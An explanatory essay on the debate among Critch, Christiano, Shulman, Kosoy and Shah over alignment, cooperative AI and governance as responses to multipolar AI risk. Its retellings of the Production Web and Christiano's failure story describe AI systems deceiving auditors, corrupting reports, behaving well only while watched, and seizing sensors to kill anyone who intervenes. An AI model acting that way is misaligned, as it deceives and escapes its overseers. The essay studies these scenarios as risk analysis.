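# One-to-one AI alignment, cooperative AI and governance: which does most to reduce multipolar risk?

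## The dispute and the three kinds of work it compares

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field works on preventing AI from causing human extinction or something about as bad, and people who join that part have to choose what to spend their careers on. One option is one-to-one alignment, which means getting a single AI system to try to do what its user wants. Another is cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems, and the people who use them, better at reaching and keeping agreements that benefit every party. A third is AI governance, which means setting and enforcing rules for those who develop and deploy AI, through law, treaties, standards or company policy. If the danger comes from many powerful systems with many owners, it is far from obvious which of these most needs another person.

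The argument over that choice took its present form in 2020 and 2021, mostly on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers on AI risk publish and criticise one another's work. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote that progress in alignment did little for human survival and would bring powerful systems into use sooner. Alignment researchers including Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah replied, as did Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run consequences of advanced AI. The disagreement is mostly about how much one more person would add, given the people already at work.

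An example of current alignment work is a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI models to reason about a written rule against covert action before acting, then measured how often the models still broke rules in secret. In cooperative AI, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), written by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In governance, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

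### What "aligned" means

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a homeowner who hires an estate agent, for example, is the agent's principal. Suppose the agent tries to get the best price, as the homeowner wants, but misreads the market and sells too cheaply. Another agent cares only about a quick commission but happens to find a buyer who pays a record sum.

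Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, makes the same distinction for AI systems. A system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds, and impact alignment if it succeeds. The hard-working agent has only intent alignment, while the lucky one has only impact alignment, and only for one sale. Christiano uses "alignment" in the intent sense, while Critch reads an influential 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein as almost entirely about impact. The difference matters here because an intent-aligned system can still do damage through ignorance, or because its principal asked for something harmful.

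Alignment may also carry an alignment tax, which is the speed, money or capability a developer gives up by using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Similarly, a haulage firm whose drivers take their rest breaks delivers parcels later than a rival whose drivers skip them. If the tax is near zero, hardly any developer has a reason to use an unaligned system, but if it is large, a careful firm may lose its customers.

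Critch distinguishes alignment from existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as morally grave as human extinction. He also distinguishes existential safety from AI safety in general, which includes the safety of self-driving cars. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he complained that he had often heard people say self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", because they used the broader term as a euphemism for preventing extinction. The distinction between alignment and existential safety matters because someone who treats them as synonyms cannot ask whether success at alignment might leave the risk of extinction unchanged, or raise it.

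### One or many humans, one or many systems

The terms for that question come from Critch and Krueger (2020), *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how technical research might lower the risk of extinction. They describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They distinguish four cases by whether there is one person or several, and one AI system or several, listing the number of people first.

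- Single/single: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, as when a person asks an assistant to manage her diary. One-to-one alignment belongs here.
- Single/multi: one stakeholder delegates to several systems, for instance a warehouse owner with a fleet of robots.
- Multi/single: several stakeholders share one system, like a committee whose members must agree on what to ask of it.
- Multi/multi: several stakeholders delegate to several systems. Rival banks that each run their own trading software are in this position already.

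Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as a "single human stakeholder" if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one, but they leave open when that holds. This matters in the later dispute because, if a company or a government can be one stakeholder, methods for aligning AI with one principal apply to much more than personal assistants.

Critch and Krueger object to perfecting the single/single case first and dealing with the rest later, because they think the single/single case will not last. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will be incentives for many stakeholders and many systems. They expect outsiders to want some control over any system powerful enough to matter. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled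 the question. The creators will also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will have reasons to build their own.

Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of whether people would cope. As grounds for optimism they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's protocols without a formal hierarchy. As grounds for pessimism they cite the First World War, when generals had not adapted to the machine gun, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms owned by competing firms interacted and share prices plunged. These examples differ most in pace. Diplomats had years to negotiate over the ozone layer, whereas the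 flash crash was over within the hour. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow. They recommend thinking through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the answers, and they expressly decline to rank their 29 research directions.

Multipolar risk is the risk that several powerful AI systems or their owners, with no single one in control, cause a catastrophe through their interaction. Farmers who share groundwater face a similar risk on a smaller scale, since together they can eventually drain every well even though each pump does exactly what its owner wants.

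Often the mechanism is a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. When a union and an employer settle after a six-week strike on a wage that both would have accepted at the start, they have needlessly lost six weeks of pay and output. The farmers' case is also a bargaining failure if a limit on pumping would have left each of them better off. In some other multipolar accidents, the parties didn't foresee the interaction and so had nothing to bargain about. The flash crash is closer to this kind.

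### Critch's scores

In November 2020, Critch scored ten existing areas of AI research out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, a ranking he and Krueger had avoided in their report five months earlier. The table lists the scores from lowest to highest, with the simplest combination of humans and AI systems to which he thinks each area applies. "None" means that the area can be studied without involving any humans.

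| Research area | What it works on | Humans / AI systems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want in a form that can guide an AI system | One / one | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training | None / one | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents, by reward, to deal with one another | None / many | 2 |
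| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | None / one | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping a system from causing unintended effects while it pursues a task | One / one | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Designing how people and machines work together | One / one | 6 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Constraining systems to make fair decisions | Many / one | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions | Many / one | 7 |
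| Interpretability | Making the reasoning of AI systems legible to people | One / one | 8 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Making it easier to hold people and institutions to account for what their systems do | Many / many | 8 |

Preference learning is the area closest to one-to-one alignment, and Critch gives it a 1 because he expects companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He makes a similar judgment about alignment as a whole, arguing that better alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner and so leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about them. He grants that alignment could still help in two ways. It might serve as a model for the larger problem of making AI as a whole compatible with human survival, but the model leaves out the interactions among many parties that he fears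 most. Someone might also use aligned AI to police the world's other AI, but he thinks this is too close to taking over the world in the name of safety.

Critch gives robustness a 1 for similar reasons. Companies cannot sell unreliable products, so they have good reason to fund this research themselves, and its results mostly let them release products earlier. He adds that people in the area seldom think at length about society or human values, so they tend to miss the consequences of what they help to build.

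The 2 for multi-agent reinforcement learning is the surprising score, because Critch believes that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries arises from the complexity of multi-agent systems. He values the area as training for researchers, who can see in it how hard it is to get several agents to behave. But he expects companies to use its results in fleets of fast-moving machines that they deploy against or alongside one another. He most likes projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting, which might prevent destructive conflicts between such fleets. He sees a danger even in these projects, because machines that cooperate well with each other may do so at the expense of humans, who are slower at it.

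Interpretability is at the other end of the table. Critch values it mainly because it could help institutions cooperate. Companies and states that run on AI could become opaque to each other, which would make cooperation harder. If outsiders can inspect a system's reasoning, agreements about it become easier to make and check. He also warned that he might lose some of his enthusiasm if the area came to serve mainly commercial or military ends.

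Accountability earns its 8 through a comparison with medicine. A pharmaceutical company needs authorisation to develop synthetic viruses, must follow set safety procedures, and has to admit outside auditors. When Critch wrote, a technology company could experiment in private with AI that might be more dangerous than most viruses, under almost no public rules. He hoped that researchers who grew uneasy about products nobody could inspect would come to feel the same about companies nobody could inspect. (Technical work that prepares the ground for regulation in this way is, to him, the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety.)

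Computational social choice, which he rates 7, matters to him because he expects that once alignment succeeds, developers will sell aligned AI widely, events will move too fast for people to follow, and algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms. He thinks this will require workable methods for making decisions on behalf of large groups. He calls leaving the problem to future AI systems "a terrible idea", because people who had not worked on it themselves could not tell whether the answers were any good.

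Critch calls the scores entirely subjective and says he made them with practically no deference to other researchers. He rates each area by what the world will probably do with a contribution to it, so a carefully chosen project can be worth far more than its area's score. He makes this point about agent foundations, where his score of 3 covers both work that he thinks could be extremely helpful and work that others could misuse.

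Still, Critch's scores only roughly follow the number of humans and machines that an area studies, so they don't fit the common picture of the dispute as alignment against cooperation, with Critch on the side of cooperation. Multi-agent learning, the technical area closest to cooperative AI, scores one point above preference learning, and interpretability, which he classes as single/single work, shares the top score. His reasons depend much more on whether a result will mostly speed up deployment or will give people outside the developing company some control over what it deploys.

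### Who holds what

Critch thinks that giving everyone a well-aligned AI system makes individuals more powerful without making society any better at surviving. In the discussion under the post, he attributed most of the extinction risk he expects from transformative AI to "robust agent-agnostic processes", which reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out their steps. His main illustration is the Production Web, a story in which automated companies gradually crowd out humanity. He would have the next researcher work on bargaining, transparency, fairness and accountability.

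Christiano thinks alignment improves safety directly. AI systems far more competent than people might pursue things no one wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do can avoid building such systems. Once developers can align AI with one principal, he expects firms and governments to use aligned AI much as they use staff today, and AI systems that represent individuals to take part in markets and democracies. He considers better institutions one of the most important goals anyone could have, but doubts that computer scientists are the best people to pursue them.

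Shulman finds it hard to see how companies and governments with well-aligned AI could drift into the disasters Critch describes, because their own systems would warn them. He worries about competition mainly because it could lead companies and governments to hand power to poorly aligned AI.

Kosoy agrees that aligned AI would not be enough, since a small group might use it to seize absolute power, or factions might go to war. She generally considers such a future better than one in which AI serves nobody, and she was not persuaded that preventing it should be researchers' main concern. She thinks any sufficiently capable AI may be good at solving coordination problems.

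Shah's position is the closest to the middle. He liked Critch's post as a guide to technical work on future governance, and he favours alignment only slightly for technical work at the margin. He estimated about a 10% chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra about it, and he was much more hopeful than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the rest.

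### The claims on which they divide

Kosoy proposed that the choice should depend on how fast each kind of alignment advances by default, how hard each is, whether progress on one has to wait for the other, and how bad it would be if AI served only an elite. Few people in the dispute would object to that list. They part company over more specific claims:

- A multipolar catastrophe can happen even though every AI system involved is well aligned with its own principal. Critch says yes; his critics suspect that stories of this kind contain an unnoticed failure of one-to-one alignment.
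- Competition leads people to give poorly aligned systems a long leash. The leash is how much an AI system may do before a human checks it, and a long one means few checks.
- Aligned advisors would talk leaders out of a race. An aligned advisor is an AI system that honestly tells its principal what it expects to follow from the principal's choices. Leaders might hear the warning and race anyway.
- Human control would survive competition if each system did what its principal wanted, because the cost of keeping humans in charge is small enough for a competitor to bear.
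- Aligned systems could work out for themselves how to cooperate, so that people need not solve the problem first.
- Existing laws and institutions, with aligned AI at their disposal, could govern an economy that runs largely on AI.
- Most of the benefit of better alignment methods passes through to safer systems. Pass-through is the share of an improvement that makes deployed systems safer instead of making deployment earlier. Critch puts it close to zero for robustness research, on the view that companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough. Christiano expects them to weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case some of the gain reaches the user.
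- Commercial incentives will pay for enough alignment research without any help from people worried about extinction, and will not do the same for cooperation and governance.

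## The Production Web: a failure of alignment or of coordination?

When Critch scored research areas in November 2020, he gave no concrete account of how the interaction of many AI systems could kill everyone. On 31 March 2021 he published several such accounts in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In each, humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Most of the discussion under the post was about one of these stories, the Production Web, and whether its ending comes from bad coordination or from ordinary misalignment.

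### The story

The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Companies that keep people in these jobs start to fall behind.

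The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and over time they build an economy of trades among themselves. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities supply a new generation of manufacturers, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms make up the production web, which can run without anything from companies outside it. One of these firms develops a software engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

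For some time people benefit, because goods and services become extremely cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail of the companies' activities. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts cannot help, because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, until humans can no longer survive.

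### Why the order of events makes no difference

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers first and their managers later. In another, banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries attract the companies with looser rules and their economies boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

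A faster version takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to set up organisations that run themselves. Within six months these organisations have contracts for mines and factories. They give away houses and food, which makes them popular and slows any official response. Early in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories that each produce five more factories a day, and people lose their land, water and air, as in the slower version.

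Critch counts the Production Web as a robust agent-agnostic process because the ending stays the same. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop a process like the Production Web, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

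Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, a mechanism that keeps bringing events back on course, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In the Production Web, competition is the control loop. A firm that leaves slow humans in charge of management, engineering or banking loses business to a firm that doesn't. Critch therefore thinks one can predict that machines will replace people without knowing in what order. He doesn't regard all such processes as harmful. For example, he endorses a proposal for a market in which suppliers of regulation compete to manage AI risks, because competition would then help rules keep pace with technology.

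The argument depends on the strength of the control loop. One reader who admired the post objected that the economy in Critch's stories nearly always adopts the most efficient change available. Real companies with a secure market can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes turn against a change. All four stories also end the same way, which is better evidence of what Critch expects than of how the economy works.

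Another, more specific gap is that Critch varies the jobs, the banks and the speed, but never the alignment of the systems. In every version the companies appear to maximise production, while their actual objectives are opaque sets of numbers left over from training. To find out whether the outcome would also stay the same if alignment varied, one would have to tell the story with systems that do serve their owners and see whether people still run out of water.

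### The objection: these systems fail their own shareholders

Kosoy replied that the management assistants and self-running organisations are plainly not aligned with their own users and owners. Critch asked her to point to a particular decision that showed this. Christiano had similar doubts, and went through the story asking what an aligned company would have done at each stage. Their objection has five steps:

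1. A company's systems are aligned with its shareholders if they are trying to get the shareholders what they want.
2. Shareholders want to spend a company's earnings on their own lives, and they certainly want to go on breathing.
3. Competition forces companies to produce a great deal and to reinvest much of what they earn, but it doesn't settle what finally happens to the proceeds. An aligned company could automate, join the web and produce about as efficiently as any other, then use the proceeds for its owners.
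4. In the story the owners receive less and less and finally die, while the machines continue to get new factories and electricity.
5. So the systems have stopped trying to serve their principals, which is misalignment in the ordinary one-to-one sense.

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the situation to the worried board. He argued that a company heading for an outcome it wanted to avoid would have every reason to ask people for help. If food and oxygen became scarce, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to secure electricity. He also found a tension with Critch's other views. Critch expects companies to solve one-to-one alignment without outside help because doing so is profitable, yet in his story the owners of very successful companies lose everything to the systems they paid for.

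The third step is the most open to challenge. If competition were so fierce that any company that spent money on its owners went under, aligned systems could not save the owners. Christiano thinks looking after people costs far too little for that to happen. His claim depends on savings rates and on how quickly a less generous competitor would grow.

The first step is complicated because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, companies today aim largely at a high share price, which is different from the good of their shareholders. For example, a pension saver may own part of a chemical company and live downstream of its plant. A system that raised the share price by poisoning the river would be doing what the company rewards its managers for, but harming one of the company's owners. Whether such a system counts as aligned depends on whether its principal is the company or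 the saver. This only partly rescues the Production Web, though, because its shareholders eventually get nothing from their investments, which is worse than suffering a side effect of them.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas he himself treated it as a matter of degree. Researchers find ways to make systems better aligned, he argued, and do not produce guarantees of perfection. He thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still have 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999 you get

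0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which for practical purposes is zero.

Critch did not say what the 0.9999 would measure, and the meaning of the result depends on that. If it is the chance that a system makes any one decision correctly, then 4 in 10⁴⁴ is the chance that it makes a million decisions without a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is only 100, and a company that made 100 mistakes in a million decisions would be very well run, provided that none of them was fatal and someone corrected them.

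Now suppose 0.9999 is the share of a system's alignment that survives each decision. About 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million, but only if nobody corrects the system. If its owner fully restores its alignment after every 1,000 decisions, alignment never falls below about 90%. If the owner waits for 100,000 decisions, it falls to less than a hundredth of one per cent before each correction. The outcome depends heavily on how often people check and repair the system, a factor that Critch's formula leaves out.

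On the first of these readings, multiplying the chances also assumes that errors are independent. Companies that run copies of one model will tend to share its flaws. If a million copies have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single flaw common to all of them, the chance that no copy fails is 99.99%. That is much better than Critch's figure, but a failure would affect every copy at once and leave no sound one to help with the repairs. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate the chance that at least one copy fails and greatly understate the chance that they all fail together.

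Critch anticipated the reply that a sufficiently aligned system might improve itself until it was perfectly aligned, so that its errors would shrink instead of multiplying. He doubted that many systems would start close enough to perfect alignment for this to happen. He also doubted that anyone could define "close enough" without knowing what the other people affected by the system were demanding.

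Critch has a better argument, which doesn't need the arithmetic. In his fuller account, companies manage to agree on simple aims, such as more production, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Their systems therefore all drift in the same direction, towards output and away from what people value. Each board could correct the drift in its own company but accepts it for fear of falling behind, while wishing the other boards would stop. This is a bargaining failure, a term Critch conceded he should have used in the original story.

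Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, but he put the systems in the story near the bottom of the scale. He considered a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further from what the owner wants a central example of misalignment. He would expect such a system from researchers who had made no progress on alignment. He said that a system that takes your property and returns it only when you supervise it every day is misaligned, even if it is pleasant to deal with.

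Christiano is right that the Production Web, as Critch first described it, is a failure of alignment, because a company whose activities kill its owners has missed their wishes by much more than one part in 10,000. Only Critch's prediction about how much alignment the market will pay for survives this objection. He expects companies to make their systems reliable enough to keep each owner competitive, and he thinks human survival demands more. If so, companies could work hard at alignment for commercial reasons and still stop too early.

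### Nearly the same events, told as an alignment failure

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him of it. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal that developers train a system to pursue is the one they care about. In the story, the systems learn the goal they are trained on, but that goal is to produce results that people will later judge to be good, and a system can achieve it by deceiving the judges. Christiano did not present the story as a forecast, because he assumed that alignment was harder, and society more competent, than he expected.

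Machine learning takes over factories, shipping, construction and investment, and designs weapons and further AI systems. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by their results. In early scandals, an automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraudulent scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the messages that would have reported its fall.

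People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. For years this works, in that nobody reports serious trouble. But machines now build and run the sensors too, and people gradually lose the ability to tell true warnings from false ones. They could still switch everything off, but neither the United States nor China will do so alone, because the country that stopped would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors, feed them good news forever, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

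In both stories, an automated economy makes people rich before it destroys them, and rivals are afraid to slow down. By the end, Critch's humans understand what is happening but are too dependent on the companies to stop it, while Christiano's never receive an alarming report. When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, since each was trying to make things look good regardless of whether people got what they wanted. Yet his list of ways humanity might have escaped includes deals made in time, wiser institutions and a competent world government, as well as better alignment methods.

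Shah, who summarised both stories in his *Alignment Newsletter* on 14 April, thought them similar and plausible. He observed that each needs a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that preventing either failure, or making it much less severe, would make both stories implausible. Critch agreed. In his post he had already compared the two ways of explaining the Production Web to describing the human body through chemistry or biology. People who focus on the agents will want to give each one a strong preference against harming humanity, while those who focus on the process will want to relieve the pressure to compete. Critch called both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary".

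If the companies in the Production Web kept their misaligned systems but agreed to slow down and leave people in control, they would gain time to discover the misalignment. If competition continued but each system served its owners, the systems would warn the owners about the water supply and use company money to protect it. Either change would stop events from unfolding as the story describes, but each has limits. People who own no shares might still go thirsty even with aligned systems. And in Christiano's story, an agreement to slow down helps only if it comes while people can still recognise a true warning.

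### Three cases that need different work

"The system was misaligned" can describe quite different events. Asking what the system told its owner and what the owner then did helps identify which work would be useful.

In Christiano's story the systems hide their drift. The adviser knows that the investment is a fraud and that its client will be angry later, but it buys anyway and reports good results. One-to-one alignment, which includes detecting deception and training systems to report bad news unprompted, is the most direct remedy. Cooperative AI would do little, since a better bargain between two companies doesn't help if both are acting on false reports. Governance can help by requiring tests before a company deploys a system, but the tests have to be able to find the deception, and designing them is alignment work.

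In Critch's later account of the Production Web, an automated chief executive may warn the board that fewer checks will make its decisions less faithful to the board's wishes, and the board may tell it to carry on because of pressure from competitors. The system has been honest, and the board has knowingly accepted a risk that it would prefer no company to take. All three kinds of work could help here. A rule that made every company keep its checks would remove the board's reason for dropping them. So would an agreement among the companies, if competition law allowed it and they could verify that everyone was complying. Alignment research could also prevent the harm by making systems that stay faithful with fewer checks, so that being cautious puts a company at less of a disadvantage.

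Finally, a system may serve its owner perfectly and harm everyone else. Suppose a factory owner wants cheap water and does not care about the village downstream. Her system legally takes the whole river and tells her exactly what it has done. More one-to-one alignment cannot help the village, because the system already does what she wants. Better bargaining will not help either, unless the villagers can offer her something or stop her. They need governance, in the form of water rights and courts that enforce them. If the owners of ten factories are draining a lake that they all need, cooperative AI can contribute more, because every owner would gain from a limit and the difficulty is agreeing on one and keeping to it. Kosoy accepted that systems aligned with different users could produce a tragedy of the commons like this, and that technical research might help to prevent it, but she objected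 that Critch's story described something else.

Another of Critch's stories, the Flash War, is a clearer example of AI causing harm without turning against the governments that use it. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but Critch argues that the practice of answering threats with threats is also a cause, and only the two governments can change that.

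Real events may combine these cases. Critch quotes an example by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in which an AI offers its owner, Bob, a thriving business now in exchange for a long-run future shaped by the AI's own strange values. Bob accepts, and the rest of the world loses. This outcome requires both an AI with bad values and an owner who accepts its offer, so either better alignment or a law against such bargains might have prevented it.

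Some of the dispute was only about words. Critch would have called the companies in his story "imperfectly aligned", but he was willing to say "misaligned" if Christiano preferred, and the label doesn't change what happens in the story. He also didn't claim to have discovered a new kind of research. He was recommending existing subjects, and he didn't mind if Kosoy counted them as alignment.

Critch and Christiano's factual disagreement is greatest over owners who hear a warning and continue anyway. Critch thinks competition will keep owners from making even modest checks, so he looks for ways to reduce the competition. Christiano thinks a system that needs such checks is flawed, and would rather fix the system. A participant in the discussion suggested that the answer depends on how much work a check takes. If a small team can realign a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned,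 and the problem is mostly competitive pressure against even a short delay. If the job takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the developers never had it under proper control.

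## How competition could put poorly aligned systems in charge

Critch thinks competition will keep directors from monitoring their software more closely, even when they learn that it is becoming less aligned. He explained how in his exchange with Christiano, using the example of an automated chief executive.

### The automated chief executive

At first, the directors meet regularly with the software that runs the company. They review its work and tell it what they would have preferred, which keeps it closer to their wishes than it would otherwise stay. Critch calls these meetings alignment check-ins. But they take time, and a rival that has given them up can close a deal while the first company waits for its directors to meet. So the directors increasingly tell the software to go ahead without them, even if it warns them of the consequences. The software is very well aligned in the sense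 that it is following their order to go faster, but that order leads it into many trade-offs they would rather have avoided.

Sensible directors can easily end up dropping their check-ins, even though every board wishes the others would keep theirs. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year if both keep their check-ins. If only one drops them, it earns 15 and its rival earns 4. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage and each still earns 10. Directors who drop the check-ins also risk losing control of the company, which they dislike as much as losing 3 a year. If the rival keeps its check-ins, dropping them is therefore worth 12 and keeping them is worth 10. If the rival drops its own, dropping them is worth 7 and keeping them is worth 4. Both boards therefore drop their check-ins, and each ends up with 7 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had kept them.

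Both boards would keep the checks, whatever the other did, if a company that dropped them alone earned only 12 and a company that kept them while its rival dropped them still earned 8. Critch's account therefore holds only if the checks lose a company a good deal of business, or if directors see little danger in dropping them. Directors will tend to see too little danger if most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In the first example, both boards would benefit from an agreement to keep the checks, and Critch hints that competition law is one reason they don't reach it.

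Christiano did not deny that directors might give such an order. He again objected to calling software aligned if it behaves well only while its owner can check it. By his reasoning, such software is misaligned even while it is being checked, just as a cashier who would steal whenever the manager left is dishonest even while the manager is there.

Directors use check-ins to catch bad conduct, but also to give the software information it lacks, such as whether they would rather close a factory or borrow money. Without this information, the software may make choices the directors dislike while still trying to serve them, so it would still be aligned in Christiano's sense. Missing check-ins can explain why a company is badly run, but not why it uses up its owners' drinking water, because the software wouldn't need a check-in to learn that the directors want to stay alive.

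### How competition lengthens the leash

Shulman wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give systems with inadequate one-to-one alignment enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. In this account, competition leads people to stop checking their systems, which is disastrous because the systems are poorly aligned.

The chance of undetected harm depends on both how reliable a system is and how often someone checks its work. Suppose a system makes a seriously harmful decision once in 10,000 times, at random. If someone checks after every 100 decisions, the chance that it has done such harm since the last check is about 1%. If someone checks after every 10,000 decisions, the chance is about 63%. With that longer interval, the system would have to make such a decision only once in a million times to bring the chance back to about 1%. Checking a hundred times as often therefore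 reduces the chance as much as making the system a hundred times as reliable. But more frequent checks require every competitor to accept more delay, or at least not to take advantage of another's. Alignment researchers can work on making systems more reliable, although companies might respond by checking even less often.

This arithmetic does not apply to a system that behaves well because someone is checking. Such a system's good record under close supervision is no evidence of how it will behave with more freedom. Its owner may give it more freedom because of that record, and its behaviour then changes as its opportunities do. Alignment research therefore has to include ways of detecting such systems.

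Shulman mentioned two ways competition could lead to disaster even if only a few giant companies and countries are in the race. One party might avoid the alignment tax and thereby outcompete the others with dangerous systems. Or an alignment failure might spread through software that many people get from one leading company or country. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk in both cases. This would require only that systems try to help their owners and not lie to them or murder them.

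Critch can accept Shulman's explanation of the danger and still prefer to work on competition. If rivalry leads owners to give their AI systems more freedom, then reducing it also gives some protection against faults that alignment researchers have missed. For Shulman, the same explanation favors working on alignment, because giving a trustworthy system more freedom does its owner little harm. How much caution competitors would give up depends on how close the race is and how badly each wants to win.

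### A race in numbers

Eight years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had put this into a formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

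A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds in building the AI, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up is content to stay behind as long as

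*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, so the size of its lead limits how much safety it chooses.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.1. The runner-up would prefer a nearly 10% chance that its own AI works to a 30% chance that its rival's does, because it places no value on the rival's success. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

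Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought the second case fairly realistic, because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* is 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

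| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity and fewer teams both reduce the risk. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has a particular reason to cut its precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Without that information, it has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against the extra risk it would run if it was going to win anyway. With two teams in that position and an enmity of 0.5, neither gains by cutting precautions at all.

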